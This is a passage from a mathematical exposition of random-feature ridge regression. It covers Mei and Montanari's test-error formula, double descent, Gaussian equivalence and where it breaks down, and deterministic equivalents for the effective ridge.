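In the proportional regime, n is of the same order as the number of linear harmonics and N stays a fixed multiple of n, so the theorems for the polynomial regime do not apply. Mei and Montanari derived the exact test error for this case in 2019.

### The formula for the limiting error

The inputs are again uniform on the sphere of radius √d, and the weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere. As d grows, n/d and N/d approach positive constants, and the ridge λ stays fixed and positive. Mei and Montanari write ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the limits of N/d and n/d, and their ridge equals λd/n in the notation used here. The activation may have corners but must not grow faster than an exponential, and μ₀, μ₁ and μ⋆ must all be nonzero. ReLU meets these conditions, with μ₁² = 0.25 and μ⋆² ≈ 0.091.

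The target consists of a constant, a linear part ⟨β, x⟩ with mean square F₁² = ‖β‖², and a nonlinear part with mean square F⋆². The linear part can be any linear function. The nonlinear part is random, with a distribution that rotations leave unchanged. One example is

(F⋆/d) · (⟨x, Gx⟩ − tr G),

where G is a d × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The matrix stays the same for all samples, so this is one fixed quadratic function once G has been chosen. As before, the label noise has variance τ².

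Mei and Montanari prove that the test error converges to

F₁² · B + (τ² + F⋆²) · V + F⋆².

B and V depend only on n/d, N/d, λ/μ⋆² and the ratio ζ = μ₁/μ⋆. B, the bias, is the error on a linear target of mean square 1 after averaging the fit over the label noise. V, the variance, is the variance that the noise adds to the predictions, as a fraction of the noise variance. The last term is the nonlinear part of the target, which the model does not learn at all. The constant part of the target does not appear because the model learns it with vanishing error.

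### Why the nonlinear part acts as noise

In the formula, V multiplies τ² + F⋆², so the nonlinear part of the target disturbs the fit exactly as label noise of the same variance would.

The first concerns the values of the nonlinear part at the n training inputs. For a random function of degree k, the correlation between its values at two different inputs is typically about 1/√B(k), where B(k) is the number of harmonics of degree k. With d = 100 and k = 2, this is 0.014. Mei and Montanari show that the whole n × n correlation matrix approaches the identity, uniformly over all degrees from 2 upwards. The n values therefore affect the regression as independent random numbers would.

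The second is that the overlap between the fitted function and each nonlinear component of the target vanishes as d grows. The model has on the order of d samples and d neurons, but there are about d²/2 quadratic harmonics.

The test error compares the fit with the true function, so it does not count the noise in a fresh label. It does include the full mean square F⋆² of the nonlinear part, which belongs to the true function, in addition to the disturbance F⋆²·V.

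Mei and Montanari checked this with ReLU features, d = 100 and n = 300, on three targets:

- x₁, with noise of variance 0.5,
- x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2, without noise,
- x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, without noise.

In each case the linear part has mean square 1, and the noise and the nonlinear part together have mean square 0.5. The theory predicts the same error for all three when error is measured against fresh labels, noise included. The simulated errors, averaged over 20 runs, were very close to one another and to the theoretical curve. They agreed even though the quadratic correlation table is still some way from the identity at this size, with eigenvalues from roughly 0.6 to 1.5, and even though the theorem does not cover the two quadratic functions, which are fixed rather than random.

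### The two equations behind B and V

B and V come from two positive numbers, g_N for the neurons and g_n for the samples. They solve

g_N = (N/d) / [ε + g_n + ζ²g_n/(1 + ζ²g_N g_n)],

g_n = (n/d) / [ε + g_N + ζ²g_N/(1 + ζ²g_N g_n)],

where ε² = (N/d) · λ/μ⋆². The paper states the equations for complex arguments. At the point that determines the test error, both solutions are purely imaginary, and g_N and g_n are their imaginary parts.

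Only the product q = g_N g_n matters in the end. Set

p = ζ²q/(1 + ζ²q).

Multiplying out the two equations and combining them gives a single one:

(N/d − p − q)(n/d − p − q) = (N/d) · (λ/μ⋆²) · q.

On average, the fitted function contains p times the target's linear part, so p = 1 means no shrinkage. The fit has d(p + q) effective parameters, of which dp describe linear functions and dq fit noise in nonlinear directions.

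In the paper, B and V are ratios of long polynomials. These factor, and in terms of p and q the result is

B = (n/d)(1 − p) · [(N/d)(1 − p) + pq] / Δ,

V = [(p + q)² + p²(N/d − 2p − 2q)] / Δ,

Δ = (N/d − p²)(n/d − p²) − (p + q − p²)².

Given the activation, the ridge and the two ratios, one solves a single equation for q and substitutes.

### How the proof works

**From the error to traces.** Let Z be the n × N matrix of feature values divided by √d, and let W be the N × N matrix of inner products between the weight vectors. The fitted coefficients are linear in the labels, so the test error is a quadratic function of the labels. Averaging over the noise and the random part of the target turns each quadratic term into the trace of a matrix. The linear part can be treated in the same way, because rotating all the inputs and weights together does not change their distribution. The error then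 depends on three traces:

error ≈ F₁²(1 − 2t₁ + t₂) + (τ² + F⋆²)t₃ + F⋆².

Here t₁ is the overlap of the fit with the linear part, and t₂ and t₃ are the mean squares that the linear part and the noise contribute to the fitted function. For example,

t₃ = (1/d) · tr[S(μ₁²W + μ⋆²I)S ZᵀZ], with S = (ZᵀZ + λ(N/d)I)⁻¹.

Each entry of the matrix μ₁²W + μ⋆²I approximates the average product of two neurons' outputs on a fresh input, without the constant part. The correlation between the linear parts of two different neurons depends on the angle between their weights, while their nonlinear parts are almost uncorrelated.

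**From traces to one log-determinant.** The trace t₃ contains the inverse S twice, with another matrix in between, so the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ alone do not determine it. Mei and Montanari therefore use a larger matrix of size N + n, with one block for the neurons, one for the samples, and Z and Zᵀ in the off-diagonal blocks. They add adjustable multiples of five known matrices to it, including the identity in the neuron block and the identity in the sample block.

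Differentiating the log-determinant of a matrix once with respect to such a multiple gives a trace that contains the inverse once, and differentiating again gives a trace that contains it twice. All three traces are combinations of such derivatives, taken at the point where the five multiples are zero. For instance, the mixed derivative for the two identity matrices is −tr(S²ZᵀZ), and multiplying this by −μ⋆²/d gives the second half of t₃.

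**Removing one row at a time.** The next step is to find the average diagonal entry of the large matrix's inverse, separately for the neuron block and the sample block. A standard identity expresses each diagonal entry of an inverse in terms of the matrix left after deleting the corresponding row and column. If the deleted column were independent of the remaining matrix, this expression would be nearly non-random and would involve only the same two averages, giving two equations to solve for them.

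The deleted column contains the activation applied to the inner product of one weight vector with each input, so it is not independent of the rest of the matrix, which involves the same inputs. Mei and Montanari first replace the vectors on the sphere with Gaussian vectors. They then split every other vector into a component along the deleted weight vector and a component perpendicular to it. The deleted column depends only on the components along that vector. The rest of the matrix depends almost entirely on the perpendicular components, apart from a low-rank correction that the proof treats explicitly.

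The result is the pair of equations for g_N and g_n. In the first equation, the g_n term that stands alone comes from the nonlinear part of the deleted neuron, which behaves like independent noise. The fraction with ζ² comes from the neuron's linear part, and its denominator accounts for the low-rank correction.

The averages determine how fast the log-determinant changes as a multiple of the identity is subtracted from the large matrix. Integrating this rate gives the log-determinant in closed form, and differentiating that formula with respect to the five multiples gives t₁, t₂ and t₃.

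*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) had used a simpler block matrix to calculate the variance of random-feature regression as λ goes to 0. That matrix does not give the bias, so the longer calculation through the log-determinant is needed.

### Why the error peaks at N = n

As λ goes to 0, the equation for q reduces to

p + q = min(N, n)/d.

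The fit then uses as many effective parameters as the smaller of N and n allows, and B and V become much simpler. With fewer neurons than samples,

B = (1 − p) · n/(n − N) and V = N/(n − N).

With more neurons than samples,

B = B_∞ + (1 − p) · n/(N − n) and V = V_∞ + n/(N − n),

where B_∞ and V_∞ are the values at infinite width:

B_∞ = (n/d)(1 − p)² / (n/d − p²) and V_∞ = p² / (n/d − p²).

Both B and V diverge at N = n, where the feature matrix is square and its smallest singular values are close to zero, so fitting the labels exactly requires very large coefficients. When N > n, p no longer depends on N, and B and V depend on N only through n/(N − n). Mei and Montanari prove that bias and variance therefore both fall steadily as neurons are added.

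Because the bias diverges, the peak appears even when the target is linear and the labels have no noise. With finitely many samples and neurons, p is below 1, so the features leave a share 1 − p of a linear function unexplained, and this share disturbs the fit in the same way as noise. In ordinary linear regression with random inputs, the bias does not diverge, and the variance alone causes the peak. The lowest error in that model also occurs with fewer parameters than samples, unless one assumes that the regression is missing some relevant variables. Random features produce a minimum at large N without this assumption.

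The table gives the values for ReLU with n/d = 3, F₁² = 1, τ² = 0.5 and F⋆² = 0. The last column uses the ridge that minimises the error at each width.

| N/n | B (λ → 0) | V (λ → 0) | Error (λ → 0) | Error with the best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1 | diverges | diverges | diverges | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.433 | 0.261 | 0.219 |
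| infinite | 0.028 | 0.322 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

Without a ridge penalty, the test error first follows the U-shaped curve of classical statistics. It starts at 1 with no neurons, falls to a minimum of about 0.90 near N = n/4, and then climbs towards the peak. After the peak, it drops below 0.90 once N exceeds about 1.9n, and its limit at infinite width is less than a quarter of the earlier minimum.

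With the best ridge, the error has no peak and falls steadily as N grows. At N = n, the best λ is about 0.23, two and a half times μ⋆². In Mei and Montanari's plots, the lowest error for every fixed λ was also at N much larger than n. Their proof that the error decreases with N covers only λ → 0 and N above n, so the statements about positive ridges come from evaluating the formula numerically.

More data can also make predictions worse. With the same target and noise, N = 3d neurons and no ridge, increasing the sample from d to 2d raises the error from 0.98 to 1.74, because n is approaching N. The error falls to 0.79 at n = 6d and to 0.145 with unlimited data, which is the share of a linear function that 3d random ReLU neurons cannot represent.

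### The simulations

The main simulation used ReLU features, a linear target with F₁² = 1, no noise and n/d = 3. Mei and Montanari ran it in several dimensions, averaging 20 runs for each point, and found that the results agreed very closely with the formula over the whole range of N/d. They used two values of the ridge, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³ in their normalisation. At N = n the formula gives an error of about 150 with the smaller ridge and 0.58 with the larger, so a ridge of only 10⁻³ removes most of the peak. At infinite width, the larger ridge raises the error only from 0.028 to 0.029.

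A second experiment also measured the training error, with d = 100, n = 300, noise variance 0.5 and a ridge parameter of 10⁻³. The training error, for which the paper also has a formula, fell steadily as N grew and was close to zero beyond N = n. The squared length of the coefficient vector, multiplied by N/d, peaked at N = n and then fell to a constant, as in the later experiment by Hu and colleagues.

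Mei and Montanari also treat this length as a measure of the model's complexity. Their finding that a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak fits that view, because the penalty directly limits the size of the coefficients.

### Infinite width is linear regression with an extra ridge

When N is much larger than n, random-feature regression becomes kernel regression. With n of order d, the kernel matrix is close to

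μ₀² + μ₁²⟨x_i, x_k⟩/d, plus μ⋆² on the diagonal.

The constant μ₀² only helps to fit the target's mean. The rest is the matrix for linear regression with a larger ridge. The fitted function is therefore close to ⟨b, x⟩ plus a constant, where b minimises

Σ_k (y_k − ⟨b, x_k⟩)² + d · [(λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁²] · ‖b‖²

for labels with their mean removed. The nonlinear part of the activation contributes μ⋆²/μ₁² to the bracket, which is 0.363 for ReLU. This is the self-induced ridge T from the kernel theory, expressed in units suited to linear regression.

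The equation for p at infinite width is

n/d = p + [(λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁²] · p/(1 − p).

For ReLU with n/d = 3 and λ → 0, the solution is p = 0.855. Then

B = 3 × 0.145² / (3 − 0.731) ≈ 0.028 and V = 0.731 / (3 − 0.731) ≈ 0.322.

With F₁² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, the error is 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.322 ≈ 0.189, as in the table. Montanari gives general formulas for the bias and variance of ridge regression in terms of an effective ridge. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, these formulas give the same B and V.

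Wide random-feature models therefore have no advantage over linear ridge regression when n is proportional to d. In this example, a linear fit to the raw inputs with a well-chosen ridge reaches the same 0.186. The nonlinearity affects the result only through the size of the extra ridge. Mei and Montanari also minimised the infinite-width error over the activation and the ridge together. Many activations attain the minimum, which equals the error of the best linear ridge regression. Adding neurons in this regime therefore helps by removing the randomness of a small set of features.

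### When no ridge is best

The linear form also shows when adding a ridge helps. Define the signal-to-noise ratio as

ρ = F₁² / (τ² + F⋆²).

For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the best value of the bracket is 1/ρ: the noisier the labels, the stronger the shrinkage should be. At infinite width the best ridge is therefore

λ = μ₁²/ρ − μ⋆²

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The change occurs at

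ρ = μ₁²/μ⋆².

Above this critical value the nonlinearity already supplies more ridge than is optimal, and adding to it makes the error worse.

For ReLU the critical ratio is 2.75, so interpolation is best when the linear part of the target accounts for more than about 73% of the label variance. The shifted activation max(u − 0.5, 0) has a larger nonlinear part relative to its linear part, and its critical ratio is lower, at 1.26.

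Mei and Montanari give the critical ratio in a form that appears to depend on n/d:

ρ⋆ = (ω₀² − ω₀) / [(1 − n/d)ω₀ + n/d],

where ω₀ is the negative solution of

ω² + [(n/d)ζ² − ζ² − 1]ω − (n/d)ζ² = 0.

Moving terms in the quadratic equation gives ω₀² − ω₀ = ζ²[(1 − n/d)ω₀ + n/d]. The fraction is therefore exactly ζ² = μ₁²/μ⋆² for every sample size. (Readers of the December 2020 version should note two slips. The formal proposition states the two cases the wrong way round, although the surrounding text and the plots have them right. The paper also defines ζ in some places as μ₁²/μ⋆², while the formulas need μ₁/μ⋆.)

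In the ReLU example, ρ = 2 is below the critical ratio, so a positive ridge is best. The optimal ridge, λ ≈ 0.034, lowers p to 0.814, raises B to 0.044 and lowers V to 0.283, which reduces the error from 0.189 to 0.186. The gain is small because ρ is not far below the critical ratio.

With much noisier labels, the ridge matters a great deal. In one setting that Mei and Montanari plot, with n/d = 10 and ρ = 1/10, the interpolating model has an error of 1.02 F₁² at infinite width, which is slightly worse than predicting a constant. The best ridge lowers the error to 0.51 F₁².

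Above the critical ratio, zero is the best non-negative ridge, but a negative ridge can give a lower error. In another of their settings, with n/d = 10 and ρ = 5, interpolation with ReLU gives an error of 0.0220 F₁² at infinite width. Ideal linear regression would reach 0.0217 F₁², which the random-feature model could match only with a ridge of about −0.04. The relative difference is larger without noise. Ordinary least squares recovers a linear target exactly from 3d samples, whereas the random-feature model still has an error of 0.028 F₁².

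Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez had already observed in 2018 that the best ridge penalty can be zero in linear regression. They attributed this to noise in the input variables, which acts as a ridge penalty. The nonlinear part of a random feature has the same effect. In 2025, Montanari still concluded that interpolation is optimal for neural-tangent models at high signal-to-noise ratio.

### What the theorem leaves open

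The theorem holds for a fixed λ > 0 as d goes to infinity, and the results for λ → 0 take that limit afterwards. Training a model until it interpolates reverses this order, since λ is already 0 at a finite d. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the order makes no difference. Away from N = n, a proof would only need to show that the smallest singular value of the feature matrix stays above a positive constant as d grows, because the fit would then change very little between a tiny ridge and none. The simulations with a ridge of 10⁻⁸ support the conjecture.

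Mei and Montanari prove the formula for a target whose nonlinear part is random, averaging over the coefficients of that part. They expect the formula to hold for any fixed nonlinear function, as their two quadratic examples suggest, but this is also still open.

Later work has partly closed these gaps. Hu and colleagues extended the analysis to higher powers of d in 2024, but left the order of the limits and fixed targets on the sphere to future work. Defilippis and colleagues treat fixed targets and give an explicit error bound at finite n and N. Their ridge can shrink to some extent as n grows, but it cannot be zero. They expect that their concentration assumption can be relaxed to include the sphere, but have not done this.

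## When random features can be replaced by Gaussian variables

While examining their proof, Mei and Montanari noticed that a much simpler model has the same limiting error as random-feature regression in the proportional regime. The simpler model replaces the nonlinear part of each neuron's output with independent Gaussian noise.

To build it, keep the random unit vectors w_1, …, w_N. For each sample, draw an input x with independent standard Gaussian coordinates and N further independent standard Gaussian variables z_1, …, z_N, and set

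u_j = μ₀ + μ₁⟨w_j, x⟩ + μ⋆z_j.

The label is ⟨β, x⟩ plus noise, and ridge regression fits it with a linear combination of the u_j. Once the weights are fixed, the u_j are jointly Gaussian, so this is linear regression with correlated Gaussian inputs. Mei and Montanari call it the Gaussian covariates model. They state that its test error converges to the same formula as for random features with a linear target, and they omit the proof because it is an easier version of the one they give for random features. Their simulations of the Gaussian model, with d = 100, n = 300 and the values of μ₁ and μ⋆ for ReLU, followed that formula closely.

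The replacement looks drastic. The true nonlinear part of a neuron,

σ(⟨w_j, x⟩) − μ₀ − μ₁⟨w_j, x⟩,

is completely determined by x, whereas z_j has nothing to do with x. But the nonlinear part has mean 0 and variance μ⋆², and it is uncorrelated with every linear function of x. For two different neurons j and l, the correlation between the nonlinear parts is about (μ₂²/μ⋆²)⟨w_j, w_l⟩². Two random unit vectors have an inner product of about 1/√d, so this correlation is of order 1/d. For ReLU with d = 100, it averages 0.009.

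Many small correlations could still add up. The squares ⟨w_j, w_l⟩² are all positive, with mean 1/d, so the nonlinear parts share a small component, but it acts like a slight change in the much larger constant μ₀. The squares typically deviate from 1/d by about √2/d. An N × N matrix of such deviations has operator norm of about 2√2·√N/d, which is 0.28 for N = d = 100 and vanishes as d grows with N/d fixed. If N is of order d², the norm does not vanish, and treating the nonlinear parts as independent noise is no longer justified.

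### From one formula to a general principle

Gaussian equivalence generalises this observation. Under Gaussian equivalence, replacing the features and the target with jointly Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances does not change the training and test errors in the limit.

Replacing random features with Gaussian variables is mostly a convenience for ridge regression, because the solution has a closed form anyway. It is more valuable for other losses, such as the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) for labels y = ±1. With Gaussian inputs, one can use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which reduces a large random minimisation problem to one with a few unknown numbers. Many researchers therefore took the equivalence as a working assumption. For example, *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) assumes that the expected errors of random-feature ridge regression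 do not change when Gaussian variables replace the kernel's eigenfunctions.

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved the equivalence for random features in the proportional regime. They assume that the inputs and first-layer weights are Gaussian and that the label is a function of ⟨ξ, x⟩ for one fixed direction ξ. The loss must be convex and smooth, such as the squared or logistic loss, and the penalty must be strongly convex, such as a ridge penalty. The minimum of the training objective then has the same limit in both models. The test errors also agree if the limit of a slightly perturbed training objective exists and is differentiable.

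In the limit, the predictions depend on the fitted coefficients only through the prediction's variance s² and its covariance c with ⟨ξ, x⟩ on a fresh input x. For example, if the label is the sign of ⟨ξ, x⟩, the fraction of misclassified inputs is arccos(c/s)/π.

Hu and Lu's theorem requires an odd activation with three bounded derivatives, so it covers the hyperbolic tangent but not ReLU. They regard this as a limitation of the proof. In their simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, averaged over 100 trials, the Gaussian predictions were accurate for ReLU with squared loss and for the hyperbolic tangent with logistic loss.

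Montanari and Saeed (2022), in *Universality of empirical risk minimization*, proved a similar result for a wider class of features, including random features and certain neural-tangent models, and a wider class of losses, including some non-convex ones. Montanari, Ruan, Saeed and Sohn (2023), in *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, extended the equivalence to the classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. This classifier can therefore fit noisy labels without harm under the same conditions as with Gaussian features.

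### Swapping one sample at a time

Hu and Lu's proof replaces the true features of the n samples with Gaussian features, one sample at a time, keeping the labels fixed. For the total change in the training objective, divided by N, to be small, each swap must change it by much less than 1/n on average. Hu and Lu bound the change per swap by N^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors, so all n swaps together change it by only about N^(−1/2).

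To bound one swap, they remove sample k and fit the model to the other n − 1 samples. The fitted coefficients are then independent of sample k in either version. Let s_k be the prediction that these coefficients give for sample k. Putting the sample back raises the minimum of the objective by approximately

min over q of [ℓ(q, y_k) + (s_k − q)²/(2γ)].

Here ℓ is the loss, and q is the prediction for sample k after refitting. The second term is how much the rest of the objective increases when that prediction moves from s_k to q. γ measures how easily the fit can move, and it is nearly the same for true and Gaussian features. Swapping one for the other therefore affects the result only through the joint distribution of the prediction s_k and the label y_k.

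The prediction is a weighted sum of N feature values. If no single weight dominates, a central limit theorem makes s_k and ⟨ξ, x_k⟩ nearly jointly Gaussian. Their means and covariances are the same in the two versions, so the expected increase in the objective is too. An earlier central limit theorem covered weights chosen independently of the data. Hu and Lu deal with weights fitted to the data, and show that none of them is too large.

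Squared loss is a special case. With ℓ(q, y) = ½(q − y)², the increase is exactly

(s_k − y_k)² / (2(1 + γ)).

With squared loss, the average increase depends only on the means and covariances of s_k and y_k. Features with the right covariances therefore give the right answer even if the predictions are not Gaussian, provided γ still approaches a common value. With logistic loss, the increase depends on the whole distribution of s_k, so the proof needs the central limit theorem.

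Montanari and Saeed move from one data set to the other along a continuous path instead of in n separate steps. They also need predictions to be nearly Gaussian and assume the features have light, Gaussian-like tails.

### A target on which the replacement fails

In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, from December 2025, Wen, Hu, Lu, Fan and Misiakiewicz studied random features with n and N both of order d². They compared two targets. The first depends on a single direction v. With t = ⟨v, x⟩ and the normalised Hermite polynomials h₂ and h₃, it is

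1 + 2h₂(t) + h₃(t).

The other target is 1 + 2q₂(x) + q₃(x), where q₂ and q₃ are random combinations of all the Hermite polynomials in d variables of degree 2 and degree 3 respectively, each scaled to mean square 1. Both targets therefore have the same variance in each degree, so the Gaussian model gives the same prediction for both.

The experiment used ReLU features, d = 50, 1,250 samples (n/d² = 0.5) and a ridge parameter of 0.001. Wen and colleagues trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, which penalises predictions that are on the wrong side of the class boundary or too close to it. They measured test error as either squared error or 0–1 loss, the fraction of examples misclassified. The table shows whether the measured error followed the Gaussian prediction.

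| Training loss | Test loss | Random polynomial | Single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared | squared | yes | yes |
| squared | 0–1 | yes | no |
| hinge | squared | yes | no |
| hinge | 0–1 | yes | no |

The random polynomial followed the prediction in all four cases. The single-direction target deviated from it whenever either loss was not quadratic. The error formulas for ridge regression with squared test error are therefore unaffected, including those that Hu and colleagues proved for higher powers of d.

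### Why a single direction makes a difference

Wen and colleagues explain the failure with a model whose features are all the normalised Hermite polynomials of degree 2: the squares (x_i² − 1)/√2 and the products x_i x_j. There are d(d + 1)/2 of them, or 1,275 for d = 50. Any weighted sum of these features has the form

f(x) = (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2

for some symmetric d × d matrix B. If B has eigenvalues b_1, …, b_d, rotating the coordinates turns f into

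f = Σ_i b_i (g_i² − 1)/√2,

with independent standard Gaussian variables g_i. Suppose f has variance 1, so that the squares of the b_i add up to 1.

If all the eigenvalues are small, f is a sum of many small independent terms and is nearly Gaussian. If one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0, f is a shifted and rescaled chi-squared variable, which is far from Gaussian. The fourth moment of f is 3 + 12 Σ_i b_i⁴, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. At d = 50 it is about 3.5 for a random B and 15 for a target that depends on one direction. By the fourth moment theorem of Nualart and Peccati, a sum of Hermite polynomials of one fixed degree, with variance 1, approaches a Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment approaches 3.

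Now fit the noiseless target f by ridge regression. The fitted function is α times the target plus a remainder, and the remainder's matrix has only small eigenvalues. On a fresh input, the remainder therefore behaves like an independent Gaussian variable rG₂ with some standard deviation r. For a random target, which is itself close to a Gaussian variable G₁, the prediction is close to

αG₁ + rG₂.

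For the target h₂(t), where t = ⟨v, x⟩, it is close to

α(t² − 1)/√2 + rG₂.

The fit still has a chi-squared component along the target direction. For both targets, the means and covariances match those of the Gaussian model, so the squared error is (1 − α)² + r².

Two targets with the same squared error can have different errors under another test loss. Take half as many samples as features, and let the ridge go to 0. The fit is then the projection of the target onto a random half of the feature space, which gives α = 1/2, r² = 1/4 and a squared error of 0.5 for either target. Now use the sign of the prediction to guess the sign of the target. In the Gaussian case, the prediction and target have correlation 0.71, and the guess is wrong for 25% of inputs. For h₂(t) it is wrong for about 29%, because a chi-squared target is more often close to zero, where a small disturbance changes the sign.

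With a training loss other than squared error, the fitted coefficients themselves change. The increase in the objective in the swapping argument then depends on more than the covariances, so the Gaussian model gives wrong values for quantities such as α and r, which can make even the squared test error wrong.

The same chi-squared component appeared with random features. Wen and colleagues trained a model with squared loss, using the activation σ(u) = u², d = 50, 2,500 samples and 1,250 neurons. Its predictions on fresh inputs were approximately Gaussian for the random target and clearly non-Gaussian for the single-direction target.

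In the proportional regime, the h₂(t) component of the fitted function disappears. Its coefficient is μ₂ Σ_j a_j⟨w_j, v⟩². If the squares of the a_j add up to 1, the sum is at most about √(3N)/d. This bound tends to zero when N/d is fixed, but the sum can stay of order one when N is of order d². Hu and Lu's theorem can therefore cover labels that depend on a single direction, even with logistic loss.

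### Keeping the target direction

The repair proposed by Wen and colleagues is to treat t = ⟨v, x⟩ exactly and make only the rest Gaussian. They set

u_j = μ₀ + μ₁⟨w_j, v⟩t + μ₂⟨w_j, v⟩²h₂(t) + g_j,

where the g_j are jointly Gaussian, independent of t, and have the covariance that the other terms leave over. The label remains the same function of t as before. The only non-Gaussian term in the features is the one with h₂(t). If the label depends on s directions, there are s(s + 1)/2 such terms, for example three for two directions. For any fixed t, the features are Gaussian, so the min-max theorem still applies.

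Even in the proportional regime, if the label is a function of h₂(t), replacing h₂(t) itself with a Gaussian variable gives wrong results. The correct results come from keeping t as the Gaussian variable and computing the label from it.

Wen and colleagues prove that the conditional model has the same limiting training error as the random features when n and N are of order d². The correction is unnecessary if the label depends on no linear direction and only on a few nearly Gaussian polynomials of higher degree, such as the random q₂ and q₃. The correction can be necessary for labels more complicated than functions of a few directions, such as ⟨v, x⟩ times a Hermite polynomial of all the coordinates.

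The proof again exchanges one sample at a time, but goes through the data twice. The first pass replaces all the parts of degree 3 and higher, and the second replaces the quadratic part outside the target direction. Using two passes helps because the features are now much larger in some directions than in others. Their second-moment matrix has one eigenvalue of order d² from the constant part and d eigenvalues of order d from the linear part. The proof must show that the fitted coefficients do not grow too large in any of these directions.

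The theorem does not strictly cover the experiment with ReLU and hinge loss, because it assumes a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient μ₁ shrinks slowly with d, a smooth loss with bounded derivatives, and a ridge that does not vanish too quickly. The proof extends to squared loss with minor changes. Proving that the test errors are equal requires further conditions on the curvature of the loss and on the limit of a perturbed objective. The conditional model still predicted the simulated errors well whenever the Gaussian model failed.

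Wen and colleagues also tested when random features can separate two classes without training error, using d = 50 and 1,125 samples and repeating each setting 60 times. As N/n increased, the probability of perfect separation rose sharply from near 0 to near 1. The conditional model closely predicted where this transition occurred, but the Gaussian model's prediction was wrong. For purely random labels, half as many neurons as samples was enough for perfect separation.

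Wen and colleagues announced two companion papers, both then still in preparation. One would extend the method to higher powers of d by conditioning on higher-degree polynomials, and the other would give explicit error formulas and applications to classification.

### Data that are not Gaussian to begin with

The failure at order d² occurs even though the inputs are Gaussian. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, study non-Gaussian feature vectors x in the proportional regime. They find that the prediction on a fresh x behaves like

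⟨m, x⟩ + an independent Gaussian variable,

where m is the average of the fitted coefficients over training sets. The predictions are therefore Gaussian only if ⟨m, x⟩ is. This has the same form as the quadratic example, in which the average fit is α times the target.

Montanari and Saeed's theorem requires predictions to be nearly Gaussian for every coefficient vector in some set that contains the fitted one. Yaakoubi and colleagues call this a significant limitation, because fitting can align the coefficients with the directions in which the data are not Gaussian.

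They also find that squared loss is exempt. In one simulation, they used 50 samples with 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution, and labels that were linear in the features plus noise. The Gaussian replacement gave the correct test error when they trained with squared loss, even though the predictions were visibly non-Gaussian. It gave the wrong test error once they mixed absolute error into the loss.

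This analysis is less certain than the theorems for random features, because it relies on a conjectured extension of the Gaussian min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data. It also assumes that the variance of the data stays bounded in every direction as the dimension grows. Random features with N of order d² and a fixed μ₁ violate that assumption, because the variance of their linear part is of order d in some directions.

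## Error formulas for any sample size, and what they predict

Each of the limit theories so far covers one way of letting n, N and d grow. For ridge regression, a single formula covers all of them, using the actual sample size and eigenvalues. It is a deterministic equivalent, which is a non-random expression that approximates the random test error with a stated error bound. Several groups first derived the formula for kernel regression by heuristic arguments, some from statistical physics, and checked it in simulations. Cheng and Montanari proved it in 2022 for strongly concentrated features, and Misiakiewicz and Saeed extended the proof to a wider class of kernels in 2024.

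### The equation for the effective ridge

Let c_j again be the target's coefficient on the eigenfunction ψ_j. The effective ridge ν is the unique non-negative solution of

n − λ/ν = K₁, where K₁ = Σ_j s_j/(s_j + ν).

With K₂ = Σ_j [s_j/(s_j + ν)]², the formula is

bias = Σ_j c_j² [ν/(s_j + ν)]² / (1 − K₂/n),

variance = τ² K₂/(n − K₂),

and the test error is the sum of the two. (One restatement in the paper by Misiakiewicz and Saeed omits the factor ν² from the bias.)

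A short calculation shows where the equation for ν comes from. Represent each input x_i by the vector z_i with entries √s_j ψ_j(x_i), so that the kernel is an inner product of two such vectors. Ridge regression inverts the matrix A = λI + Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ. Let A_i be the same matrix without sample i, and let u = z_iᵀ A_i⁻¹ z_i. A standard identity gives

A⁻¹z_i = A_i⁻¹z_i / (1 + u).

If u is nearly the same for every sample, each sample counts with weight 1/(1 + u), and A behaves on average like a diagonal matrix with entries λ + n s_j/(1 + u). This has two consequences:

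- The regression keeps a share s_j/(s_j + ν) of each coefficient, with ν = λ(1 + u)/n.
- Averaging u over inputs gives u = (1 + u)K₁/n, so K₁ = n − n/(1 + u).

Since n/(1 + u) equals λ/ν, the second line is the equation for ν. Only the step that treats u as a constant requires assumptions about the eigenfunctions.

K₁ is the number of effective parameters in the fit. An interpolating fit (λ = 0) has exactly n. For ReLU features with unlimited width, d = 50 and n = 354, the solution is ν ≈ 0.000245. Of the 354 effective parameters, 1 is for the constant, 48 are for linear functions, 259 for quadratic functions and 46 for higher degrees. Quadratic functions account for most of the parameters because there are 1,274 quadratic coefficients, even though the regression recovers only 20% of each.

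K₂ determines how much the sample disturbs the fit. Let R be the error on a fresh noisy label, which is the test error plus τ². The formula is equivalent to

R = shrinkage error + τ² + (K₂/n) R,

where the shrinkage error is Σ_j c_j² [ν/(s_j + ν)]², the quantity in the 2021 theorem. Whatever the model cannot predict in a label acts as noise, and a share K₂/n of it ends up in the predictions. In the ReLU example K₂ is 99, so R is 1.39 times the shrinkage error plus noise. An amount equal to 39% of the noise variance reaches the predictions, compared with about a third in the earlier, rougher estimate. For the fourth-degree target without noise, the formula gives a test error of 0.63.

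### How accurate it is

Misiakiewicz and Saeed bound the gap between the formula and the true error by a small fraction of R, rather than of the total variance as in the 2021 theorem. So if the formula gives 0.001, the true error is close to 0.001, not just close to zero.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed's proof does not assume a spectral gap. It covers any target that has a finite mean square and a high-degree part without very heavy tails, whereas Cheng and Montanari's work covered only very smooth targets, those with a finite sum Σ_j c_j²/s_j².

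For data on the sphere, the relative mistake is at most of order

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

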